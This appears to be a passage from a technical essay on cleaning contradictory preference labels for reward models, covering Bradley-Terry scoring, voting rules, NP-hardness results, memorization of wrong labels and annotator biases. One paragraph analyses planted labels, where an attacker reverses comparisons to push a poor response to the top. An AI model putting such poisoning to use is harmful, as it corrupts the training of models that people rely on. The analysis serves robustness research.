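Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, and a score gap of 0.04 gives a flip rate of 49 percent. Braverman and Mossel's proof allows flip rates to vary as long as they all stay below one half by a fixed margin. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) notes that the maximum-likelihood interpretation also requires all flip rates to be the same. With enough close pairs, Bradley-Terry noise violates both conditions.

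The maximum consistent subset is then no longer the best estimate. *Sorting from Noisy Information*, by Braverman and Mossel (2009), shows that in general each label's weight should be the log-odds that it is right, log((1 − p)/p). In the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds equal the score gap, so a surprising result between two very unequal responses should count for more. We don't know the gaps in advance, but we can estimate them from the labels by minimizing the usual training loss, which is easy because the loss is convex.

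The two estimates can disagree. In the example with 33 labels, the maximum consistent subset gives the order A, B, C, but the Bradley-Terry scores put B first. These scores always rank responses by number of wins when every pair has the same number of labels. B's 11 to 0 result against C suggests that B is far better than C, while A is barely better than C.

Counting wins also works without a common flip rate. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that this method recovers the top k responses if the response in place k is sufficiently more likely to beat a random opponent than the next one is.

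Differences in skill between annotators are easier to handle, as long as we know their flip rates. The closeness guarantee still holds if every annotator is right more than half the time by a fixed margin, but the most likely order now maximizes the total *weight* of the satisfied labels. A label has weight log 19, or 2.9, if its annotator has a flip rate of 5 percent, log 3, or 1.1, if the flip rate is 25 percent, and zero if the annotator guesses. If one annotator with a 5 percent flip rate prefers A and two with 25 percent flip rates prefer B, the odds are 19 to 9 in favor of A, although without weights we would keep the two labels for B.

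### Shared biases and planted labels

If annotators make independent mistakes, having more of them label each comparison and taking the majority vote helps. When each annotator is wrong 25 percent of the time, the majority of five is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 25 percent of the time.

Braverman and Mossel note that their proof works if each label is right with probability at least 1 − p whatever the other labels are, which is a weaker condition than full independence. A shared bias breaks this condition. Suppose all annotators always prefer the longer response. Their labels contain no cycles, so the maximum consistent subset contains every label, and the most likely order under the independent-error model ranks the responses by length. More labels make this wrong order look more certain. To correct the bias, we would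 have to include it in the model or obtain labels from people who don't share it.

Planted labels can do similar damage to the rank of a single response. If someone reverses labels so that the worst of 100 responses wins all 99 of its comparisons, at most 2 percent of the data changes. The order that agrees with the most labels must then put that response first, because moving it to the top from any lower position would make the order agree with more labels.

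If every pair has a label, an attacker can do only limited damage to the whole order. An order that differs from the true one can fit the labels as well only if at least half of the labels on the pairs where they disagree are wrong. At a flip rate of 25 percent, about a quarter of those labels are already wrong by chance, so the attacker must make another quarter wrong. If the attacker plants b labels, the best order misorders at most about 4b pairs, plus a number of order n from random errors. The closeness guarantee still holds in this weaker form, but the maximum consistent subset is no longer the most likely one, because planted labels aren't random errors.

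Even this weaker guarantee can fail when data is sparse. For example, if only one label connects two groups, it determines the order of every pair across them, so an attacker who plants that label can reverse every such pair.

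## When one reward function must explain labels on different prompts

Labels on different prompts have no responses in common, so they can't form a cycle in the comparison graph. They can still conflict, because one reward function has to score all the responses. If that function is a weighted sum of features, then unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find weights that satisfy noticeably more than half the labels, even when some choice of weights satisfies almost all of them. A large neural reward model avoids most of these conflicts because it can fit almost any set of labels, including the wrong ones.

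### From labels to inequalities

A linear reward function describes each response by k numbers, called features, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. If φ(x, y) is the list of features of response y to prompt x, and w is the list of weights, then r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). A label that prefers y to y′ therefore requires

w · d > 0, where d = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′).

A feature that depends on both the prompt and the response, such as "word count if the prompt asks for a joke, otherwise zero", can resolve a conflict, but one that depends only on the prompt can't, because it cancels out of d.

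w · d is positive when d lies on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. That side is a halfspace, so keeping as many labels as possible means finding the halfspace that contains the most difference vectors. In optimization, this is the maximum feasible subsystem problem of finding the largest subset of linear inequalities that can hold together when not all of them can.

Linear programming can find weights that satisfy every label, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. If such weights exist, we can multiply them by a large enough number to make every w · d at least 1, so we can use these inequalities as the constraints.

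Ranking the responses to a single prompt is the special case in which each response has its own feature, which is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The weights are then the responses' scores, and the difference vectors around any cycle add up to zero.

### Three labels that can't all hold

Suppose the only features are the number of paragraphs, with weight a, and the number of examples, with weight b. Annotators have labeled one pair of responses for each of three prompts.

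| Prompt | Preferred response, compared with the rejected one | Difference vector | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two more paragraphs, one fewer example | (2, −1) | 2a − b > 0 |
| 2 | one fewer paragraph, two more examples | (−1, 2) | −a + 2b > 0 |
| 3 | one fewer paragraph, one fewer example | (−1, −1) | −a − b > 0 |

The left sides of the three conditions add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, but any two can. The weights (1, 1) satisfy the first two labels, (0, −1) satisfy the first and third, and (−1, 0) satisfy the last two. A maximum consistent subset therefore has two labels, and the data gives no reason to prefer any of the three possible pairs. The comparison graph contains only three separate arrows, so they form no cycle, but the Bradley-Terry loss is still lowest when all the score gaps are zero, as it is with a cycle.

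By a version of Farkas's lemma, a set of labels is inconsistent exactly when we can multiply some of the difference vectors by positive numbers so that they add up to zero. *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) studies minimal conflicts, in which removing any one label makes the rest consistent. With k features, a minimal conflict contains at most k + 1 labels, so two were enough when word count was the only feature.

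Cleaning must delete at least one label from every minimal conflict, just as it must delete an arrow from every cycle in a comparison graph. A simple search finds the shortest cycle, but small conflicts are harder to find. For linear inequalities in general, Amaldi and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a conflict whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

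With two features, we can find the best weights (a, b) by testing a finite set of directions. Half of all directions satisfy any given label, and the three boundary lines divide the plane into six sectors. All weights in a sector satisfy the same labels, so we only need to test one direction per sector. With m labels there are at most 2m sectors. With k features, the number of regions grows roughly like m^(k − 1), so this method quickly becomes impractical as k increases. Ten features and 10,000 labels can produce about 5 × 10^30 regions.

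### Beating one half is NP-hard

Real comparison graphs are easy to clean because they split into small pieces by prompt. A shared reward function removes this advantage, since every label constrains the same weights.

Keeping half the labels is still easy. For any w where w · d is nonzero for every label, either w or −w satisfies at least half of them. Amaldi and Kann (1995), in *The complexity and approximability of finding maximum feasible subsystems of linear relations*, proved that finding the largest number of labels one w can satisfy is NP-hard, even if every entry of every difference vector is 1 or −1. They also proved that approximating this maximum within some ratio below 1 is NP-hard. For the next decade, the strongest known result ruled out only ratios above 84/85, or about 0.988.

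Two groups independently lowered the limit to one half in 2006. In *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues proved that for any fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples, even if some halfspace agrees with 1 − ε of them. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved the same result when every feature is 0 or 1.

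These are the same numbers as for ordering responses, but the halfspace result never depended on the unique games conjecture, as the ordering result did until October 2026. A label under a linear reward function can involve every weight, while an ordering label involves only two responses. Feldman and colleagues note that such constraints on many variables at once made their task much simpler.

Their proof starts with linear equations. They show that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some solution satisfies almost all the equations from systems in which every candidate solution misses almost all of them by a clear margin. They then turn equations into inequalities. We can replace an equation u · w = b with the pair

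u · w > b − δ and u · w < b + δ,

for some small δ. Weights that solve the equation satisfy both inequalities, and weights that miss it by more than δ satisfy exactly one. Almost all the inequalities can therefore hold in the first kind of system, but barely more than half can in the second.

To show that cleaning labels is hard, we also have to write these inequalities as labels. For u · w > c, we create a prompt with two responses. The preferred response has features u and an extra feature equal to −c, and the rejected response's features are all zero. If the extra feature has weight w₀, the label requires u · w > c w₀. For u · w < c, we reverse the signs of all the preferred response's features. Both labels in a pair can hold only if w₀ is positive, and we can then rescale the weights so that w₀ = 1. The labels are therefore exactly as hard to satisfy as the inequalities.

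The limit of one half still applies if the algorithm may return a polynomial reward function of any fixed degree. *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds* (Bhattacharyya et al., 2018) proves that this holds even when a linear function would satisfy almost all the labels.

An unrestricted function could memorize the given labels, so for such functions the question is whether we can predict new ones. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) shows that no efficient algorithm can always predict new labels noticeably better than guessing, even if some halfspace is almost always right. The result assumes that certain random systems of XOR equations are hard to recognize as unsatisfiable, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

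There is also no evidence that solvers can handle instances as large as preference data would produce. Politecnico di Milano's *The MaxFS problem* reports that the available exact and heuristic methods cannot handle systems from digital broadcasting and protein folding with up to millions of inequalities and thousands of variables.

### When errors are random or bounded

If a true set of weights exists and each label is independently wrong with probability p < 1/2, learning becomes easy. *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy linear threshold functions* (Blum and colleagues, 1996) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem that works for any distribution of examples. Random flips multiply the average signal from each pair by 1 − 2p, so a flip rate of 25 percent halves the signal but leaves its direction unchanged. The main difficulty is that a few extremely long vectors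 can dominate the rest. The algorithm first removes a small share of the examples so that no remaining one is an extreme outlier in any direction. It then runs a modified perceptron, which repeatedly adjusts the weights toward examples they get wrong.

Flip rates usually vary because some pairs are harder to judge than others. Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, each pair has its own unknown flip rate of at most η < 1/2. This is harder to handle than a flip rate of η everywhere, even though some labels are more reliable, because the amount by which errors weaken each signal is now unknown.

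*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) proves that minimizing any single convex function of w · d, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, can fail completely under bounded noise.

| Difference vector | Share of all labels | Wrong within the group | Satisfied by (1, 1) | Satisfied by the Bradley-Terry weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
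| (0, 1) | 50% | none | 50% | 0% |
| (10, 0) | 10% | none | 10% | 10% |
| (100, 100) | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | 16% | 84% | 34% |

The loss is lowest at weights of about (0.103, −0.099), which satisfy fewer than half of the labels. Labels in the last group are correct 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.4, so the two weights must nearly cancel. The middle group raises the first weight, so the second must be negative to compensate. The fitted weights violate every label in the largest group, even though all of those labels are correct.

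The example works because its labels violate the Bradley-Terry model, under which annotators should almost never misjudge the most unequal pairs. If the labels follow that model with a linear reward, minimizing the loss recovers the true weights, given enough data.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for bounded noise, with an error rate of at most η + ε on new examples for any fixed ε > 0. The simplest version assumes that no true score gap is very close to zero. Its loss adds (1 − η)|w · d| for each violated label and subtracts η|w · d| for each satisfied one. If the weights get a pair wrong at rate e, the average loss on that pair is (e − η)|w · d|. The true weights have e ≤ η on every pair, so the minimum loss is at most zero. The minimizing weights must therefore have an overall error rate of about η or less on the pairs with |w · d| above some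 threshold. The algorithm uses these weights only for those pairs and repeats the process on the rest.

The result is a list of linear functions for different kinds of pairs, which isn't a reward function and can produce cycles. Suppose the first function scores A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, and decides only pairs whose scores differ by more than 1.5. The second scores them as 2, 1 and 0, and decides all other pairs. Together they rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

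*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gets the same error rate with a single set of weights. Its algorithm resembles the perceptron but divides each adjustment by the pair's score gap, |w · d|, plus a small constant, so pairs with large gaps can't dominate. It needs about as many examples as the best known methods for random flips. A variant covers models like Bradley-Terry if each pair's flip rate is no higher than the model predicts.

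In the example with three groups, η is 40 percent, so these guarantees cover about 60 percent of the labels, while the true weights match 84 percent. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a gap is probably unavoidable. If Learning with Errors, a problem behind much modern encryption, is hard to solve, then no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate below some constant multiple of η, even if almost no labels are wrong overall.

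If the difference vectors follow a normal distribution, known algorithms achieve an error rate within a constant factor of the best halfspace's, even against an adversary. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves a limit for halfspaces through the origin, the kind that preference labels produce. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring the error rate to within slightly less than 1/√(log k) of the best, where k is the number of features. This gap shrinks very slowly as k grows, so it remains substantial even with thousands of features.

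### Enough features remove every conflict

The three conflicting labels become consistent if we add a third feature on which the first pair differs by 1 and the other two pairs don't differ. The weights (−1, 0, 3) then satisfy all three. More generally, k features can satisfy any k labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent, because we can solve w · d = 1 for all of them at once. Thomas Cover's 1965 formula gives k features an even chance of satisfying 2k random labels on pairs in general position. A reward model whose last layer takes 4,096 features as input could therefore satisfy about 8,000 random labels by adjusting that layer alone, and training usually adjusts the other layers too.

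A sufficiently large network can satisfy any set of labels that contains no opposite labels or cycles. If a dataset has one label on one pair per prompt, such a network can satisfy every label, so the maximum consistent subset is the whole dataset. Finding this subset is trivial, but it doesn't help identify which labels are wrong.

Which labels look contradictory therefore depends on the model. A reward function based only on word count couldn't fit the labels on both the legal summaries and the jokes, but a large enough network can fit even randomly assigned labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes early experiments in which standard deep networks memorized entire datasets with random labels.

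### When networks memorize wrong labels

Even if a network will eventually fit every label, the order in which it fits them might show which ones are wrong. According to *ChronoSelect*, many methods for noisy data rely on the observation that networks learn simple patterns from correct labels first and fit the exceptions later. If so, a label whose loss stays low during training is probably correct.

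*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures memorization in small networks trained on labels with known errors. With 20 percent of the labels corrupted, the networks still predicted the correct label for 96 percent of the corrupted examples after five passes over the data. With 80 percent corrupted, they did so for 83 percent. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between the third and sixth passes. Memorization began around the tenth pass, and after 200 passes the networks reproduced 96 to 98 percent of the wrong labels.

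Networks sometimes fit wrong labels faster than correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), this happened early in training when networks learned arithmetic, and larger networks memorized sooner. The gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong. Networks also fitted wrong labels faster on images of handwritten digits when each training step used the whole dataset. Neither experiment involved reward models, so they don't settle how well loss would identify bad preference labels.

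The Bradley-Terry loss has its largest gradients on labels the model violates, so wrong labels have a large influence once the model has learned the general pattern. If the model scores the better response 2 points higher, a wrong label produces a gradient about seven times as large as a correct one. In a small model, the gradients from many correct labels on similar pairs oppose it, because all these pairs depend on the same few weights. A large model can change the scores for the mislabeled pair and leave the others almost unchanged.

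Reward models seem to memorize quickly. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, says that performance collapsed when its reward models were trained on the same data a second time. The team therefore trained for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which other reward models had relabeled, and then used about 350,000 better ones. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), reward models preferentially memorized pairs with a high preference margin, although memorizing low-margin pairs might have helped them more. The paper calls for research on whether the Bradley-Terry loss is responsible.

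Wrong labels don't always ruin a reward model, even when it trains on them several times. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for five passes over the data, using a loss for graded preferences. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response, the model scored 84.3 percent with the original labels, 75.7 percent with half the labels random, and 53.2 percent with all of them random. If a random label has the right direction half the time, making half the labels random reverses about a quarter of them. The result fits the theory of random flips, in which errors at that rate halve the signal but don't change its direction.

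In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that high flip rates force a reward model to memorize errors. They study yes-or-no feedback, such as likes, on single responses. If the flip rate for a response is ρ, the expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the correct label plus ρ times the loss on the wrong one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes a similar argument.

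This formula alone doesn't explain memorization when ρ is below one half. At a flip rate of 25 percent, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of 75 percent, which matches how often that label is recorded. Memorization occurs because the training data usually has only one recorded label per example, and a large model can fit that label whether it is right or wrong.

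Pan and colleagues point out that you generally can't determine each example's flip rate from the noisy labels alone. A single label on a pair could be a reliable judgment or a lucky guess, and fitting a model that satisfies every label doesn't show which. Their method therefore uses a small set of verified labels, which could come from expert audits or repeated annotation.

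## What a reward model learns from a contradiction-free subset

The maximum consistent subset may be the wrong data to train on, even when a computer can find it. Deleting contradictions and training on them are two different voting rules, which can rank the same responses differently. Deletion works well when the contradictions are mistakes about a shared ranking, but when they come from close calls or from annotators who want different things, it discards information that the Bradley-Terry loss would have used. Deletion also leaves in errors that all the annotators share.

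### Training on all six labels

Ordinary training doesn't need consistent labels. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the scores, so gradient descent can minimize it whether or not the comparison graph has cycles. The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's score is the difference between its predicted and actual number of wins, so the two are equal for every response at the minimum.

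The four-response example has the labels A over B, B over C, C over A, A over D, C over D and D over B. A and C each win two of their three comparisons, and B and D each win one. Suppose A and C have the same score, and B and D have a score that is lower by g. The model then expects A to win half a comparison against C and σ(g) against each of the other two, so

1/2 + 2σ(g) = 2.

This gives σ(g) = 3/4 and g = ln 3, or about 1.1. The equations for the other three responses give the same gap.

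The maximum consistent subset leaves out the label B over C and gives the order C, A, D, B. Both methods rank A and C above B and D, but only deletion separates C from A and D from B. With all the labels, the Bradley-Terry loss balances C's win over A against its loss to the weak response B. Deleting the label B over C removes C's only loss.

### Contradictions keep the scores finite

The loss on the five remaining labels has no minimum. If C, A, D and B have the scores 3t, 2t, t and 0, every preferred response scores at least t higher than the rejected one. The loss approaches zero as t grows, so training can always reduce it by moving the scores further apart.

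Finite best scores exist and are unique, up to an added constant, exactly when the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that we can get from any response to any other along the arrows. Lester Ford described this condition in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it in graph terms.

If the graph isn't strongly connected, we can split the responses into two groups so that no response in the second group is labeled as better than one in the first. Raising every score in the first group by the same amount reduces the loss if there are any labels between the groups. Otherwise it leaves the loss unchanged, so the gap between the groups is arbitrary. In a strongly connected graph, every label lies on a cycle, so pulling the scores far apart makes the loss on some label very large.

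A graph with two or more responses and no cycles can't be strongly connected, because paths from A to B and back would form a cycle. A consistent subset therefore never has finite best scores. Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the estimated win probabilities can then be 0 or 1.

In practice, something such as a penalty on large scores or a limit on training time stops the scores from growing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores, which guarantees a unique minimum. But the size of the penalty largely determines the gaps between scores. Suppose ten annotators compare A and B, and we add 0.005 times the sum of the squared scores to the total loss.

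| Labels for A and for B | Score gap from all ten labels | Score gap after deleting the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 8 and 2 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

After deletion, a narrow majority looks almost as strong as a unanimous one. With the same labels, a penalty ten times as large would reduce the gap in the last row from 5.4 to 3.5. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. With a drift penalty of β = 1, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5, and a gap of 5.4 by about 220.

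Datasets with one label per pair and one pair per prompt lose nothing in this way, because they have no cycles to delete. Their comparison graphs never satisfied Ford's condition, so a reward model has to learn the strength of a preference from similar labels on other prompts. Deletion does the most damage to datasets with several annotators per pair, which cost the most to collect.

Some methods get finite scores from a graph that isn't strongly connected. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) alters the win counts so that the graph always becomes strongly connected. Any such method has to put cycles back into cleaned data.

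### Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule

Kemeny's rule is to choose the order that satisfies the most labels. This is the most likely order if annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) prove in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that finding this order is equivalent to finding a minimum feedback arc set when each arrow is weighted by its majority's margin.

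If every pair of responses has the same number of labels, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their total wins, which is Borda's rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The higher a response's score, the larger the share of comparisons the model predicts it will win against a randomly chosen response, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

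In the earlier example with eleven annotators, Kemeny's rule puts A first, while Borda's rule puts B first because B won all 11 comparisons with C. If we remove C, which both rules rank last, Borda's rule puts A first instead, because A beat B by 6 to 5. Kemeny's order for the remaining responses never has to change when we remove the last-ranked one, because a better order for them would also have improved the full order.

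The two rules can differ much more than this. According to a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin, which Jiang and colleagues quote, Borda's rule always ranks Kemeny's first choice above Kemeny's last choice, and Kemeny's rule always ranks Borda's first choice above Borda's last choice. Otherwise, the two rankings can be completely different.

Developers often change the voting rule even without deleting whole cycles. Halpern and colleagues point out that many replace the annotations on each pair with a single majority label before training. The Bradley-Terry loss then ranks responses by how many opponents they beat, which is Copeland's rule. In the example with eleven annotators, this change alone moves A to first place.

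Neither deletion nor averaging handles near-duplicates well, and they are common because language models often express the same answer in several ways. Under Borda's rule, each extra copy of C adds 11 wins to B's total but only 6 to A's. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by the share of the response space closest to it, so several near-copies together count about as much as one response. The result depends on how we measure distance between responses.

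Duplicates can also change which labels are deleted. Suppose that after canceling opposite labels, three labels remain for A over B, five for B over C and five for C over A. The smallest deletion that removes the cycle is the three labels for A over B, which leaves the order B, C, A. If we add a copy of B with the same results, there are six labels for A over B or its copy, ten for B or its copy over C, and still five for C over A. The smallest deletion is now the five labels for C over A, which moves A from last place to first.

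### Three groups with consistent rankings

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators have the rankings from the Condorcet paradox: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each group labels each pair once. Each group's labels are consistent, but the majority labels form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

No order satisfies more than five of the nine labels, so cleaning the data requires deleting four. The order A, B, C is one of three equally good choices.

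| Group's ranking | Its labels | Labels that the order A, B, C keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A over B, B over C, A over C | all three |
| B, C, A | B over C, C over A, B over A | B over C |
| C, A, B | C over A, A over B, C over B | A over B |

Cleaning produces data that matches one group's opinion exactly and removes two thirds of everyone else's labels as errors. The algorithm's tie-breaking rule determines which group keeps all its labels.

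When the groups differ in size, one person can determine which order is best. If the groups have 34, 33 and 33 members, the best order is A, B, C, and cleaning keeps all 102 labels from the first group and 66 of the 198 from the other two. If the extra member is in the second group instead, the best order is B, C, A, which moves A from first place to last.

The Bradley-Terry loss on all the labels gives three equal scores if the groups are the same size. With 34, 33 and 33 members, it puts A ahead of C by only about 0.03. This is a better summary of an almost evenly divided population, but it doesn't distinguish that population from one in which every annotator tossed a coin.

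Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which averaging hurts a minority. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. If 80 percent of the labels are against this information, the Bradley-Terry loss gives it a reward ln 4, or about 1.4, lower than the other content. Deleting labels to remove the contradictions would make this worse, because it would discard the other 20 percent and make the opposition look unanimous.

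### Errors that cause no contradictions

Cleaning removes nothing when all annotators share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses. If only most of them share it, cleaning tends to remove labels given by the annotators who ignored length. Lambert warns in *Lecture 8* that such systematic biases pass directly from the data into the model.

Such biases are measurable in real data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of two responses used formatting such as lists, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. These figures don't prove that the annotators were wrong, since lists can make a response clearer.

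The team then rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon, vagueness or flattery. On average, these features had a slightly negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) but a clearly positive one with a reward model's choices (0.36). The model had therefore learned to reward features that people didn't value for their own sake.

Deleting contradictory labels can strengthen a moderate bias. Suppose each annotator has a 65.5 percent chance of choosing the formatted response when two responses are equally good. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss on many such labels gives formatting a reward advantage of about 0.64. If five annotators label each pair and we delete the minority labels, the formatted response wins 77 percent of the pairs, and more annotators would raise this share.

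To correct for a shared bias, *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a term for a declared attribute, such as length, to the predicted preference. In its simplest form, the log-odds that an annotator prefers A to B become

r(A) − r(B) + b × (length of A − length of B),

and we discard the last term after training. Someone still has to decide that length is a bias, because the labels would look the same if longer responses really were better. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead add training pairs in which the exaggerated response is the rejected one.

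Both methods target biases that the developer has already identified, and correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized length while training a small language model. The model's responses became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some of the best reward models now overcorrect and penalize long responses.

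### When deletion is the better choice

Deletion is easiest to defend when a contradiction comes from a mistake. Suppose the annotator in the six-label example meant to choose C over B but clicked the wrong button. The intended labels all agree with the order C, A, D, B, and deletion recovers that order. Training on the recorded labels ties C with A and D with B, so one misclick keeps the model from learning two correct preferences. Deletion can be defended the same way when columns in a data file were swapped, or when a question has a right answer, such as which of two programs runs correctly.

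Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues that estimating the most likely ranking makes sense if people have noisy views of one truth, but not if they have legitimate differences in values. This objection applies to both Kemeny's rule and the usual statistical reading of the Bradley-Terry loss. When people's values differ, Micha recommends choosing a rule by the properties we want it to have, such as never reversing a unanimous preference.

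The Bradley-Terry loss has this property if each response has its own free score and each annotator ranks all the responses, but it may not when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Pairs with large feature differences can then dominate the fit, as in the earlier example with three groups of difference vectors. Deleting labels would have helped in that example, but finding the weights that satisfy the most labels is NP-hard in general. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm for linear rewards that violates fewer unanimous and majority preferences than minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss does, including on data with Condorcet cycles.

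Labeling the same pairs many times can help show whether cycles come from random mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The same condition holds for any model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this condition on seven language models that repeatedly compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for a single noisy ranking to explain.

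A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, the best mixture had the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings. But multiple rankings don't always reflect different values. For Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives, the best mixture had the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings, even though only one order is correct. Some of its cycles there must come from systematic mistakes rather than random slips or legitimate disagreement.

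### Separate models for separate groups

If we know who gave each label, we can train one reward model per group. In the example with three groups, this satisfies all nine labels. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use these models. A chatbot can show a response that suits each group, follow the preferences a user states, or pick a group's model at random each time.

Without annotator identities, the groups may be impossible to recover. If half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, C, A and half A, C, B, so no number of anonymous pairwise labels can distinguish these two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that identifying the groups requires rankings of three or more responses. In this example, one full ranking from each annotator would be enough.

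Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, and doesn't try to recover the groups. In one experiment, some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the training data didn't record which. The model predicted a wide distribution where the two goals conflicted. A developer can then have the language model avoid responses that would score very badly on one of the goals.

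### Models that allow cycles

A model can also predict the preference between two responses without giving each a score. The General Preference Model represents each response as a list of numbers and uses both lists to compute the log-odds that the first response is preferred, so that swapping the responses changes only the sign of the log-odds.

In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that A beats B are proportional to the sine of the angle from A to B. If we place A, B and C at 120-degree intervals and set the constant to 0.8, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. This matches the majorities among the three groups exactly, which no set of scores can do.

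No point on the circle can represent a response D that beats all three, because D beats only responses less than 180 degrees ahead of it, and three evenly spaced points never fit within half a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dimensions solves this for some cycles, but that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for all of them. Their own model adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term, which is bounded, so D always wins if its score is high enough. They report small gains over the Bradley-Terry model.

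A model that allows cycles doesn't identify a best response, so we need another rule for choosing one. A maximal lottery picks responses at random, with probabilities such that no other response or mixture of responses beats it on average. For the three equal groups, it picks A, B and C each a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model by training it against versions of itself.

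Halpern and colleagues bound how far a maximal lottery can fall short of the best response. They assume that each annotator's private rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another are η times the difference in reward. For large η, the best response's average reward is at most about η/2 times that of the maximal lottery. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator has a better worst-case factor. The worst-case factor for Borda's top-ranked response is at least about η.

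However, preserving a cycle also preserves any mistake in it. In the six-label example, the maximal lottery picks A, B and C a third of the time each and never picks D. B gets the same probability as C only because of the label B over C. If that label was a misclick, the language model will give B, the worst response, a third of the time.

### Measuring the cyclic part

HodgeRank, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduced, keeps all the labels, ranks the responses and measures how much of the data the ranking fails to explain. For each pair, let Y(A, B) be the share of labels that prefer A minus the share that prefer B. HodgeRank chooses scores s that minimize the sum of

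(s(A) − s(B) − Y(A, B))²

over all pairs, with each pair weighted by its number of labels. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly even for large graphs. On balanced data, the scores rank the responses by Borda's rule.

The differences that remain form the cyclic part of the data. In the six-label example, A and C score 0.25 and B and D score −0.25. The cyclic part accounts for five sixths of the sum of squares, although deleting one label would remove every cycle. The label B over C has the largest remaining difference, 1.5, and no other exceeds 1. Least squares therefore singles out the same label as deletion does, and we can have someone check it before removing anything. For the three equal groups, all the scores are zero and the data is entirely cyclic, so we have no reason to trust any ranking.

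HodgeRank can also show which parts of a ranking are reliable. It separates inconsistencies within triples of responses from those that appear only in longer cycles. If nearly all of them are within triples, the order of close neighbors may be doubtful while the broad order is sound. Jiang and colleagues applied the method to Netflix ratings of six films, where the cyclic part made up 30 percent of the sum of squares. The inconsistency was larger than the score difference in only two triples, and the doubtful pair in both was *Witness* and *October Sky*.

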